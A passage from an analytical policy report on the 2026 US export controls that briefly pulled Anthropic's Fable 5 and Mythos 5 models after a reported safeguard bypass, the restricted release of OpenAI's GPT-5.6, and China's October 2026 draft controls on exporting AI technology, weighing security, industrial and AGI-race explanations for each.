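The White House was also preparing an executive order on new models. Trump abruptly postponed it in late May, after the White House had invited AI executives to the signing, then signed a nearly identical version on 2 June (Lennett, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, 2026). Under the order, the director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking abilities (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Developers can volunteer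 to let the government use such a model for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The May draft had allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14 (BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026). Trump added that nothing in this part of the order authorised compulsory licensing of new models.

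Three days later he signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which promises "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries". It told the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt the best commercial models quickly and make sure no supplier could disable a model they depended on. They were also to end contracts with companies that repeatedly acted against these policies, and to help willing developers vet their staff and prevent distillation.

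On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a more limited group. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 lacks some of the safeguards, as National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains.

### Eighteen days

On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned the administration that Fable 5's safeguards could be bypassed. Jassy, whose company is a major investor in Anthropic, was answering a request from officials for feedback, according to Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*, which relays Politico's reporting. Within a day the treasury secretary, the White House cyber director and the president's chief of staff had met to discuss the model. Dario Amodei joined three calls with senior officials and argued that they had misunderstood the problem.

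Officials first wanted Anthropic to take Fable 5 down voluntarily, and reportedly gave it 90 minutes. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* quotes one official calling export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". A letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, reached Anthropic at 5:21 that afternoon. It required an individual licence for each foreign release "until further notice" and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic withdrew both models worldwide.

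Two weeks of talks followed. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of organisations to use Mythos 5, including their foreign employees, and extended this to Anthropic's foreign employees. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), his letter credited the company with "significant progress" and mentioned a commitment to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases, but did not elaborate. Fable 5 stayed off the market until 30 June, when Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. He cited a new evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by them, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

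### How a release in California becomes an export

If an Indian engineer is working in San Francisco on a temporary visa and a colleague shows her the source code of a controlled program, American law treats this as an export to India. This is called a "deemed export", and the law counts it because she could take the knowledge home. If she had a green card (permanent residence), she would not count as a foreign person and her colleague would not need a licence.

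Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that users of Fable 5 never see its weights, architecture or source code, so it is "a considerable stretch" to say that Anthropic releases the technology to them. BIS explained in 2016 that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release. Its rules also exclude object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Commerce could point to the risk of distillation, but that is also laborious, and the possibility of reconstruction does not make object code a release under the rules. The concept of a release best fits Anthropic's own engineers, some of whom work directly with the weights.

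Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence. According to Just Security, Commerce had fairly regularly sent such letters to companies exporting chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Lutnick cited a military-intelligence regulation that covers only particular countries, but applied it to the whole world. On 18 June, members of Congress asked in the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) whether the department had completed the consultation and public notice that the law requires. Five days later Legion, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to have the order set aside.

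A government that planned to keep foreigners from using American models for years would probably want a firmer legal basis. From the letter, it seems more likely that officials wanted one product off the market by the weekend and used the quickest power they had.

### What officials feared and how Anthropic answered

Lutnick wrote that military-intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Other officials spoke more about the safeguards. David Sacks, who had been Trump's AI adviser, wrote that Amodei had dismissed the reported bypass as not serious and refused to fix it. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked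 group had used Mythos. That claim comes from one unnamed person, who may have meant the South Korean company.

Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow. In the demonstration it reviewed, the technique had exposed a few minor flaws that were already known, and other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find such flaws without any bypass. The American government, Britain's AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, and nobody had found a "universal" bypass, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic warned that if Washington withdrew a model whenever someone found a narrow bypass, no developer could release anything new.

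Anthropic was describing what the technique had achieved so far, but officials had to consider what somebody might do with it next. Mythos-class models could already complete simulated attacks on company networks, and Anthropic expected that someone would eventually find a universal bypass. A possible future bypass is a reason to monitor the model closely and repair it quickly, as Anthropic said it was doing, but withdrawing the model would require a much stronger reason. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, told the Post that Fable had got the death penalty for a speeding offence, and many other security experts also thought the response excessive.

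### What a fear of hackers explains

The order came one day after a warning about hacking. Nothing that week had brought a rival's AGI closer, and an official who feared one would have had the same reason to act when Anthropic released Fable 5 that Tuesday, whether or not its safeguards had a flaw. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was a leading figure in the talks. He had been warning Wall Street about models that find and exploit software flaws faster than people can (Insurance Journal, 2026).

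The way Washington lifted the controls also fits a concern about misuse. During the talks, an official told the Post that the administration would lift them once Anthropic had accounted for everyone with access to Mythos and strengthened Fable's safeguards. Washington then released Mythos 5 first, although it has fewer safeguards, because officials knew who its users would be. Fable 5, which anyone could use, was released later.

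The main difficulty with the hacking explanation is that the order left Americans free to use Fable 5, so a criminal in Ohio could have exploited the same flaw as one in Minsk. Prosecutors can reach the one in Ohio more easily, and Trump had told them on 2 June to prioritize crimes committed with AI, but prosecution would not help a hospital whose computers had already stopped working.

The limits of the law explain this better. Export controls let Commerce stop releases to foreigners, and Trump had just disclaimed any power to license new models at home. Officials had spent most of the Friday asking Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 from everyone. When it refused, they used a power that covered only foreigners. Some of them may have realised that using it would force Anthropic to switch the model off for Americans too.

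Applying the order to allies also makes some sense as a security measure. The Chinese hackers of 2025 had posed as employees of legitimate security firms, and a hacker in Shanghai can easily appear to be in Toronto. An order that covered only China and Russia would have been easier to defend in court but would have stopped few competent spies.

The reported flaw was in safeguards that Mythos 5 partly lacked anyway, so a fear of hackers does not explain why the US government took the model away from vetted organisations. Officials may have wanted to find out who had Mythos 5 after the episode with the 50 extra recipients. But many recipients were using it to defend their systems, and they went without it for two weeks.

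### What a wish to stay ahead explains

One week before the letter, Trump had promised a decisive and enduring advantage in AI. Although that phrase resembles the decisive strategic advantage that AGI theorists discuss, the advantage in the memorandum comes mostly from getting good models to American soldiers and analysts quickly. An army could want that even if AI never improved again. Only a few lines of the memorandum, such as those on distillation, are about keeping the technology from rivals.

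The order's effect on foreign employees is better evidence. Homeland Security News Wire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites a report by The Information that administration officials had earlier suggested barring foreigners at American laboratories from frontier models altogether, but dropped the idea from the executive order after the industry objected. A bypass of Fable 5's safeguards is no reason to keep the model from the engineers who built those safeguards. Officials who wanted to keep the engineers out were presumably worried about spies, or about researchers who might later take their knowledge to a competitor.

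The State of AI describes foreign-born engineers across the industry worrying that the government would apply the same reasoning to their employers. Graylin and Rosenwasser put the foreign-born share of technical staff at the leading laboratories at up to 70% and conclude that such a ban would shut most engineers out of their own company's best models. This overstates the effect, because many foreign-born engineers are citizens or permanent residents, whom the order did not cover. Such a ban would still have deprived the laboratories of many skilled people. A government racing to reach AGI first would want them at work, unless it thought the risk of espionage outweighed their contribution.

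The evidence from June suggests that officials did not hold that view firmly. Anthropic's foreign employees were among the first people to get Mythos 5 back, and the memorandum of 5 June had included an offer to help companies vet their staff rather than dismiss them. The letter may have covered employees only because the standard definition of a foreign person includes them. The people who had suggested a general ban also seem unlikely to have got their way on 12 June, since the order named two models and left foreign engineers free to work on Anthropic's others.

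The greatest problem for this explanation is that Washington let foreigners use both models again after 18 days, while the models were still among the best in the world. That makes no sense if the aim was to preserve a lasting lead. Officials could have wanted a short lead in hacking, so that American organisations could repair their systems before foreign hackers had the same tool, but that motive is about present security. Much of the concern about the South Korean company was also about present security, since a Chinese agency with access to Mythos could have broken into networks that summer. The agency could also have passed the model's answers to Chinese developers, a risk to both present security and the American lead.

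### What the quarrel with the Pentagon explains

Earlier in 2026 Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon, which wanted to use them for all lawful purposes, labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", a category meant for suppliers that an enemy might use to sabotage military systems, and Anthropic sued. The company had also lobbied against the administration's attempt to override state AI laws and employed several people who had worked for Biden.

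This history clearly influenced the push for export controls. The Pentagon was among the agencies pushing for them, and one official told the Post that colleagues who had argued for months over Mythos had united against Anthropic as a common enemy. The official also complained that Anthropic had not complied with the voluntary testing arranged by the executive order. But that order was only ten days old, and officials had 60 days to design the process. Mondaq reports that Anthropic had shown the government Fable 5 before releasing it.

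Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute, but he would have done so even if there was one. Better evidence against a connection is that the warning came from Amazon, which stood to lose money if Anthropic suffered. Officials also spent hours seeking a voluntary withdrawal, which would have spared the company a public order. And they lifted the controls while the lawsuit over the Pentagon's label was still going on, although keeping them would have put strong pressure on Anthropic to settle. That last fact is weaker evidence than it seems, because two weeks of controls were enough if the purpose was, as RUSI suspects, to show every developer what Washington could do.

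The dispute more plausibly affected how officials judged the warning, making them less patient without creating their fear of hackers. Amodei told them that the flaw was minor, and they had to decide whether to believe him. They might have given a company they trusted a week to investigate, but after the quarrel over weapons and the 50 undisclosed recipients, they gave Anthropic 90 minutes.

### The request to OpenAI

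On the evening of the order, Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* reasoned that if it was a real policy and not retribution for the Pentagon dispute, other laboratories would face the same restrictions. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* calls the partners government-approved. OpenAI's statement, which Mayer Brown quotes, says more cautiously that the company had "shared" their participation with the government.

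| | Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| When officials stepped in | Three days after the release | Before general release |
| What they did | Required licences, under threat of penalties | Asked for a limited release |
| Who lost access or had to wait | Foreigners under the order; in practice everyone | Everyone outside the chosen group |
| How long it was to last | Until further notice; 18 days in the end | OpenAI expected wider access within weeks |

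OpenAI was on much better terms with Washington, so the request is evidence against the idea that officials restricted Anthropic only because they disliked it. When officials could ask for whatever they wanted, without relying on export law, they asked for a limit that kept out most Americans as well. This suggests that the Anthropic order emphasized nationality because of export law, not because officials believed only foreigners were dangerous.

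The two companies still had very different experiences, because OpenAI could plan a gradual release while Anthropic had to withdraw a product that customers had already built into their work. Timing explains some of the difference, since officials heard about the problem with Fable 5 only after its release. OpenAI had also just seen what happened to a competitor that refused a request, so it is hard to say how voluntary OpenAI's agreement was. An official had told the Post in mid-June that the administration did not intend to move against other companies' products. The administration either changed its mind or did not consider its request to OpenAI such a move.

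These decisions gave the government a say over who gets new models, which it had lacked a year before. Officials had reviewed the recipients of Mythos, approved the list attached to the letter of 26 June, and learned the names of OpenAI's partners. By 29 June critics were attacking the limits on both companies (Combs, 2026, *Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire*). The process promised in the executive order took shape that summer, but many of its details remained confidential (Tucker, 2026, *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*). Outsiders therefore can't check whether officials apply the same standard to each developer.

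Present security concerns best explain the order. They account for the trigger, the request to take Fable 5 down for everyone, the conditions for lifting the controls and the similar request to OpenAI. Officials' distrust of Anthropic probably explains why a disagreement over one flaw led to an order rather than a repair. Some officials may also have wanted to keep foreigners away from frontier models for longer, and the earlier proposal about employees shows that the idea had already been raised. But a fear of AGI isn't needed to explain anything in the order, and it is hard to reconcile with the order's early end.

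This conclusion relies heavily on anonymous officials, who had reason to present their decision as a reluctant response to a danger. Anthropic disputes parts of their account but agrees that the reported bypass triggered the order. The Post's owner, Jeff Bezos, is also Amazon's executive chairman.

### How allies read the episode

The motive mattered less to allied governments than the fact that Washington could cut off their access overnight. The order made no exception for Britain, whose AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards weeks earlier. Axios reports that losing the models weakened allies' cyber capabilities. When Washington relaxed the order on 26 June, Anthropic said the approval was for American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure, so most defenders in allied countries had to wait until the end of the month.

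European leaders met Trump, Amodei and other AI executives at the G7 summit in Evian that June. RUSI says they did not discuss the order and the meeting was inconclusive. Trump said afterwards that Anthropic was no longer a national security threat, but his administration kept the controls in place. RUSI sees the meeting as Europeans trying to join a conversation between the White House and one company, and expects such episodes to strengthen their desire for "AI sovereignty", the ability to build and run advanced AI without depending on another country.

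Europe was already moving in that direction. The European Commission had announced measures to support European AI tools and computing infrastructure, and a group of companies including BAE Systems and Thales UK planned a British frontier model. Such projects take months to prepare, so the June order cannot have caused them, but it gave their supporters a vivid example to cite. The Japanese developer Sakana soon advertised its Fugu Ultra model as free of export-control risk, and Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen.

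RUSI also expects poorer countries to rely more on open-weight models, many of them Chinese, which Washington cannot withdraw. If they do, Chinese developers will gain customers because of an order meant to keep American models from Chinese spies.

Some American companies had anticipated this problem. After Trump's tariffs of April 2025, Microsoft promised European customers that it would go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its cloud services there. Anthropic negotiated rather than sued, and its foreign customers had to wait for the outcome of talks they were not part of.

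## Is China guarding against American AGI or protecting its own technology?

In the summer of 2026, China's commerce ministry met some of the country's leading AI developers to discuss limiting foreigners' access to their best models. The draft it published that October would still let foreigners use those models online, but it would restrict the weights, source code and know-how they would need to run or build such models themselves. If the government were mainly worried about what foreigners might do with Chinese AI, it would probably have restricted the online services first.

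### The summer talks

*Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report of 8 July carried by The Straits Times, cites three unnamed people who said officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai over the previous month. The state planning agency also took part in the talks, which covered the most advanced models, both closed and open-weight, including unreleased ones. According to one source, officials also considered making the theft of AI technology a national security offence and limiting who could invest in Chinese AI start-ups.

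Two of the sources said the authorities were deeply worried that Anthropic's Mythos, which could exploit flaws in Chinese software, might be used by Washington against China. Zhou Hongyi, whose company 360 sells security software to the Chinese government, had said publicly that China needed a Mythos of its own. The worry was about an American model that already existed, and it is a good reason to repair software or build a rival model. But keeping Chinese models at home would not protect Chinese networks from Mythos. Keeping them at home would make sense only if officials expected a Chinese model to become as good at hacking and wanted to keep that ability to themselves.

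The talks took place in the weeks around Washington's order on Anthropic's models, but Chinese lawyers had discussed similar limits before the order. At a roundtable in May, legal experts proposed that developers of basic open-source tools should only have to file paperwork, while more advanced technology would go through a security review. Developers would have to keep the most sensitive frontier models secret or offer them only within China. A journal of the Supreme People's Court published a summary of the roundtable.

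### Keeping companies and researchers at home

In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders that had moved to Singapore, for $2 billion. Manus makes an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own. In April 2026 China's state planning agency ordered Meta to undo the purchase. Manus had built its agent largely on other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude, so Beijing can hardly have been guarding a dangerous frontier model. It more likely wanted to keep an American competitor from acquiring a successful Chinese team, and to discourage other start-ups from moving abroad as Manus had.

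Officials also investigated other start-ups that had left, to see whether they had broken export control laws. In early June the government tightened its rules on overseas deals that involve Chinese investors, technology or data.

In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were also advising leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers not to visit the United States. Officials reportedly feared that travellers would reveal how advanced Chinese AI had become, or that Washington would detain them and use them in negotiations, as many in China believe it did with a Huawei executive arrested in Canada in 2018. The Straits Times has since reported that China expanded its travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms.

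China's limits on researchers fit a fear of American AGI better than its other measures do. An engineer who moves from Hangzhou to San Francisco brings years of unpublished know-how, which an American laboratory with far more computing power could put to better use. But a government that cared only about its companies' profits would also want to keep such people.

### What the October draft covers

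A draft issued on 16 October by China's ministries of commerce and of science and technology would ban exports of six of the 23 AI technologies it lists and require a licence for the other 17, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a guide by the Chinese law firm JT&N. The ministries took comments until 15 November, and there is no sign that they had adopted a final list by the end of that month.

One entry covers the core technology of large models: weights, source code, architecture, important checkpoints (copies saved during training) and methods for training a model or running it faster. A model falls under this entry if it meets any of three conditions:

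- its developer used at least 10^26 operations to train it
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
- it ranks among the world's top ten in certain respects at the time of export.

The first condition would not have covered any Chinese model when the draft appeared. ChinaTalk cites estimates that the largest Chinese training runs had used about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the limit. Four Chinese models already had more than 2 trillion parameters: Moonshot's Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two of Alibaba's Qwen models.

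Many Chinese developers can build models with that many parameters without much training computation because they use a design called mixture of experts, in which only a small part of the model processes each token (a short piece of text). Training takes roughly six operations per token for each parameter in use. Suppose a model has 2 trillion parameters, uses 50 billion of them at a time and is trained on 30 trillion tokens. Its training takes 6 × (5 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of the limit. If it used all its parameters for every token, training would take 3.6 × 10^26 operations, well over the limit. A rule based on training computation alone would therefore not cover most of China's best models.

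The ranking condition is much vaguer. It covers overall performance, specialised abilities, worldwide use, safety and training efficiency, and the draft does not specify whose rankings count. A mediocre model could qualify because many people use it.

Other entries restrict models based on their training data. The ministries would ban exports of models trained on China's "core data", its most sensitive category, and require a licence for models trained on "important data", whose leak might endanger national security, the economy or public safety. A developer would need permission even if the data stayed in China, presumably because a model can sometimes reproduce its training data. JT&N notes exceptions for data that anyone can legally obtain and for models whose training data is no more than 0.1% important data, provided the developer meets several other conditions.

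The list also includes designs for advanced AI and memory chips, and methods for linking more than 10,000 AI chips into one system.

Since the day the draft appeared, companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies, including exports already under way. ChinaTalk says no earlier revision of the list required this, and thinks officials want better information before they decide what to license. It also interprets the requirement to register when a company comes under foreign control as a way to write the Manus decision into the rules.

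Registration has not stopped releases so far. DeepSeek and MiniMax registered, published models and licensed them abroad within a week, according to a social media account linked to the state broadcaster. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) quotes the account's assurance that companies could continue selling "as usual".

### A service without the means to copy it

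Whether a Chinese company would need a licence to offer foreigners a restricted model depends on how they would use it.

| How foreigners get the model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through an API, app or website | No licence |
| In a lightweight version on their own devices | No licence |
| From the Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Licence, which may be automatic |
| By downloading weights the company publishes | Automatic licence to publish; no control once public |
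| By receiving the unpublished model to run themselves | Ordinary licence |

Leaving online services open would be odd if officials mainly feared foreign hackers, since the hackers who used Claude in 2025 needed only accounts. Officials could reasonably restrict weights more tightly than services, because a company can watch for misuse of its own service and block customers, but cannot control someone who has the weights. That reasoning fails when officials automatically allow companies to publish the weights. A foreign bank that wants a private copy of an unpublished model would have to wait for a decision, while the model's developer could release it to everyone, including criminals, with a simple filing.

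Protecting trade secrets explains the draft better than guarding against American AGI does. When a Chinese developer publishes weights, it usually keeps its training data and much of its training code private. A foreign competitor would need them to build the next version, and the draft would stop companies from selling them without permission. Foreigners could still copy a model's abilities by distillation through the open services.

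The ranking condition also suits a government that wants to protect its industry. Ranking in the top ten for safety does not make a model dangerous, and a model that is cheap to train mainly threatens competitors. In answers published in full in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), the ministry says it will remove technologies from the list once they are outdated. An outdated model may still be able to break into a hospital's computers, but restricting its export does little good once foreigners have better models.

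The same announcement covers 12 technologies for making solar panels, an industry China dominates and one unrelated to AGI. The ministry mentions solar power's uses in space and defence, but the entries concern efficient mass production, such as polysilicon lines that make at least 30,000 tonnes a year. A country trying to keep its manufacturing lead would choose similar limits. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) interprets the earlier addition of battery manufacturing as a sign that China was confident it led the world in that field.

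Even automatic licences would give officials advance notice of each release and let them end automatic approval if a model worried them. The companies may have obtained the lenient terms themselves, since officials were discussing limits on access to both open and closed models in July, and the ministry says it listened to the main companies before publishing the draft. Also in July, Jamison (2026) argued in *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*, a commentary for the American Enterprise Institute, that hoarding AI would reduce China's influence. His criticism applies better to the limits Reuters said were under discussion than to the October proposal, which lets Chinese companies keep winning foreign users.

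### The concern about malicious software

The commerce ministry's first reason for the AI entries is that non-state groups could launch attacks by using some of the technologies to make AI write and alter malicious code by itself. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reports that the ministry called this a threat to "the shared security of humanity" as well as to China.

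This concern plausibly explains some of the bans. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists bans on AI that generates malicious code and automatically changes it to avoid detection, and on high-performance agents for sensitive uses such as defence. Tools that find software flaws would need only a licence, which makes sense because defenders use them too. The exemption for online services applies to the restricted models, so a company could not use it to sell the banned malware tools online. In biology, the ministries would ban exports of techniques for making viruses and bacteria more dangerous. The reasons for all these controls would remain even if AI stopped improving.

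A government would also want to keep its own cyberweapons secret, whether or not it cared about humanity. Whichever reason explains the bans, they address present security concerns.

Fears about hacking explain very little of the rest of the draft. If Chinese officials had mainly feared that models such as Kimi K3 could break into company networks, they would have required developers to test a model's hacking abilities before publishing it. The draft instead sets a threshold for the number of parameters, which a developer could avoid by building a slightly smaller model.

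The ministry also says that AI should remain under human control and that countries should work together to reduce the risk of losing control. This concern could be about far more powerful future systems. But losing control of AI would endanger everyone, including its maker, which is a different threat from an American laboratory using AGI to dominate China. Automatic permission to publish model weights also does little to keep AI under anyone's control.

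### How far China copied Washington

When the Biden administration announced its worldwide licensing system in January 2025, a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry called the restrictions on chips and model weights "the misuse of export controls", according to SHINE's *China firmly opposes US restrictions on AI exports*. Twenty-one months later, the ministry proposed its own controls on weights, starting at the same threshold of 10^26 operations. It said that all major economies restricted such technologies to some degree and that China was following international practice.

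The draft resembles that American rule in other ways. Neither restricts published weights or requires a licence for ordinary use of a model over the internet. The American order of June 2026 restricted such use, so the Chinese draft was closer to the rule Washington had abandoned than to its latest decision. This is evidence against simple retaliation, because Washington had stopped enforcing the weight control 17 months before the draft appeared. A California law on AI safety also uses the 10^26 threshold, and Chinese officials may have borrowed it because regulators already knew it.

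China added a limit on parameters and a top-ten test, neither of which was in the American rule. These conditions mattered most for its own industry. Without them, China would have controlled none of the models its companies had released.

Analysts have nonetheless described the draft as an answer to foreign governments. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia told KSL that it could be seen as a response to Western sovereignty requirements for AI and other technologies. Ryan Etzcorn, a consultant at Ankura China Advisors, said in The Straits Times that Beijing was signalling it would not stand still just because relations with the West had steadied. Both may be right about the timing, but China has long used the list to prevent forced sales of its technology. In 2020 it added algorithms after Trump threatened to ban TikTok unless an American company bought its US business. This gave Beijing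 a say over any sale that included TikTok's recommendation system, and the 2026 clause on foreign control would give it the same power over AI companies.

China could also use the new controls in bargaining, as it did with rare earths, but they would be a weaker threat. A factory that runs out of rare-earth magnets has to stop, whereas someone who has downloaded Qwen can keep using it whatever Beijing decides. Chinese chip designs would give even less leverage, since foreign buyers can get better chips from Nvidia.

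China later restricted exports of walking robots, effective 29 December 2026. According to *中国对部分腿式机器人及相关软件技术实施出口管制* in the Singapore newspaper 联合早报, the rule covers robots that can work in extreme cold, communicate by satellite or run at 20 kilometres an hour. A soldier might need these capabilities, so Beijing evidently can write military criteria when it wants to. It did not do so in the condition that a model rank in the top ten for efficiency or popularity.

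### Do Chinese leaders expect AGI?

The Chinese term for AGI can also mean general-purpose AI, including an ordinary chatbot. In April 2023 the Politburo, about two dozen of the Communist Party's most senior leaders, used the term when it said that China should attach importance to developing the technology and guard against its risks. The next month, the city of Beijing published measures to promote it. Because the term is ambiguous, these officials may have been preparing for machines as capable as people or trying to catch up with ChatGPT.

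China's national plans mostly concern industry and everyday use. In 2017 the government set out to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core industry worth more than a trillion yuan. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aimed for new smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. China could meet these targets with models far less capable than AGI.

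Xi Jinping has spoken in similar terms. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, he called for self-reliance in chips and basic software, and for AI that served practical applications. At the World AI Conference in 2026, he described AI as a new engine of economic growth and urged countries to encourage open source and sharing. The second speech is weaker evidence of his private beliefs because he was speaking partly to foreign governments that China wanted as customers and partners.

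Specialists disagree about whether China is trying to reach AGI first. In November 2024 Jacob Helberg, then a member of the US-China commission that had recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI, said that China was racing towards AGI. William Hannas and colleagues at CSET had found serious work on general AI, including attempts to imitate the brain, in Chinese research papers. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, argued in 2025 that there was little evidence of a Chinese race to AGI or superintelligence, and that American talk of one could become self-fulfilling.

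They may all be partly right, because Chinese companies and scientists can pursue AGI without a government plan to get there first. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in February 2025 that AGI was his company's main objective, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has described it as his goal. Xi met Liang the same month. He has surely heard the idea, but he may not believe it.

China's leaders could also fear an American AGI without saying so, because admitting it would make China look weak. Their private discussions rarely become public, so their decisions are better evidence than the lack of a quotation. If they thought an American laboratory was close to permanent dominance, they would have had good reason to keep their rare-earth controls, yet they traded them away for a year. They would also have wanted to keep efficient training methods from American laboratories, which have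 the chips to use them on a larger scale. But the draft exempts methods that Chinese researchers have already published, and it promises quick approval for joint research that uses foreign resources.

The desire to protect Chinese technology therefore explains the draft as a whole much better than fear of American AGI does. Some officials may hold that fear, and it may have influenced the travel limits, but they would have written a stricter rule if it had been their main concern.

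### What the unwanted H200s reveal

Beijing began to discourage purchases of Nvidia's chips before Trump approved the H200. In July 2025, the month Washington cleared the H20 for sale to China, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to answer claims that the chip had security flaws. Nvidia denied building in any back door. That November, Reuters reported that Beijing had told new data centres with state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. In January 2026, Reuters reported that customs officials had said H200s could not enter the country, although the government later reportedly allowed a few large companies to buy some.

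Beijing gave up much of the computing power that half a million H200s would have provided, which might have doubled China's supply. It did so to protect Huawei's sales, which would help Huawei make more and better chips later. Some people take this as proof that China is not racing to AGI. A government that expected the race to end within two or three years would have wanted every chip it could get, so Beijing probably did not think those years would be decisive.

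China may still be interested in AGI. A country that expected AGI in ten years might also choose domestic chips, because it would need a supply that no foreign government could cut off. Washington's reversals on the H20 gave Beijing enough reason to doubt that Nvidia would be a reliable supplier, whether China wanted chips for AGI or only for banks and factories.

Refusing the H200 also set China back less than it seems, because Chinese companies could still use Nvidia's chips in other countries. The October draft would make that easier by granting automatic licences when Chinese companies move restricted technology to data centres they build and run abroad, or have their chips made in foreign factories. Beijing apparently wanted its developers to have foreign computing power as long as this did not take customers from Huawei at home. The American rule of November 2026 will make foreign computing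 power much harder to get for companies that rent large numbers of American chips. If Beijing still refuses H200s after its developers have lost those chips, that will be much better evidence that it sees no urgent race.
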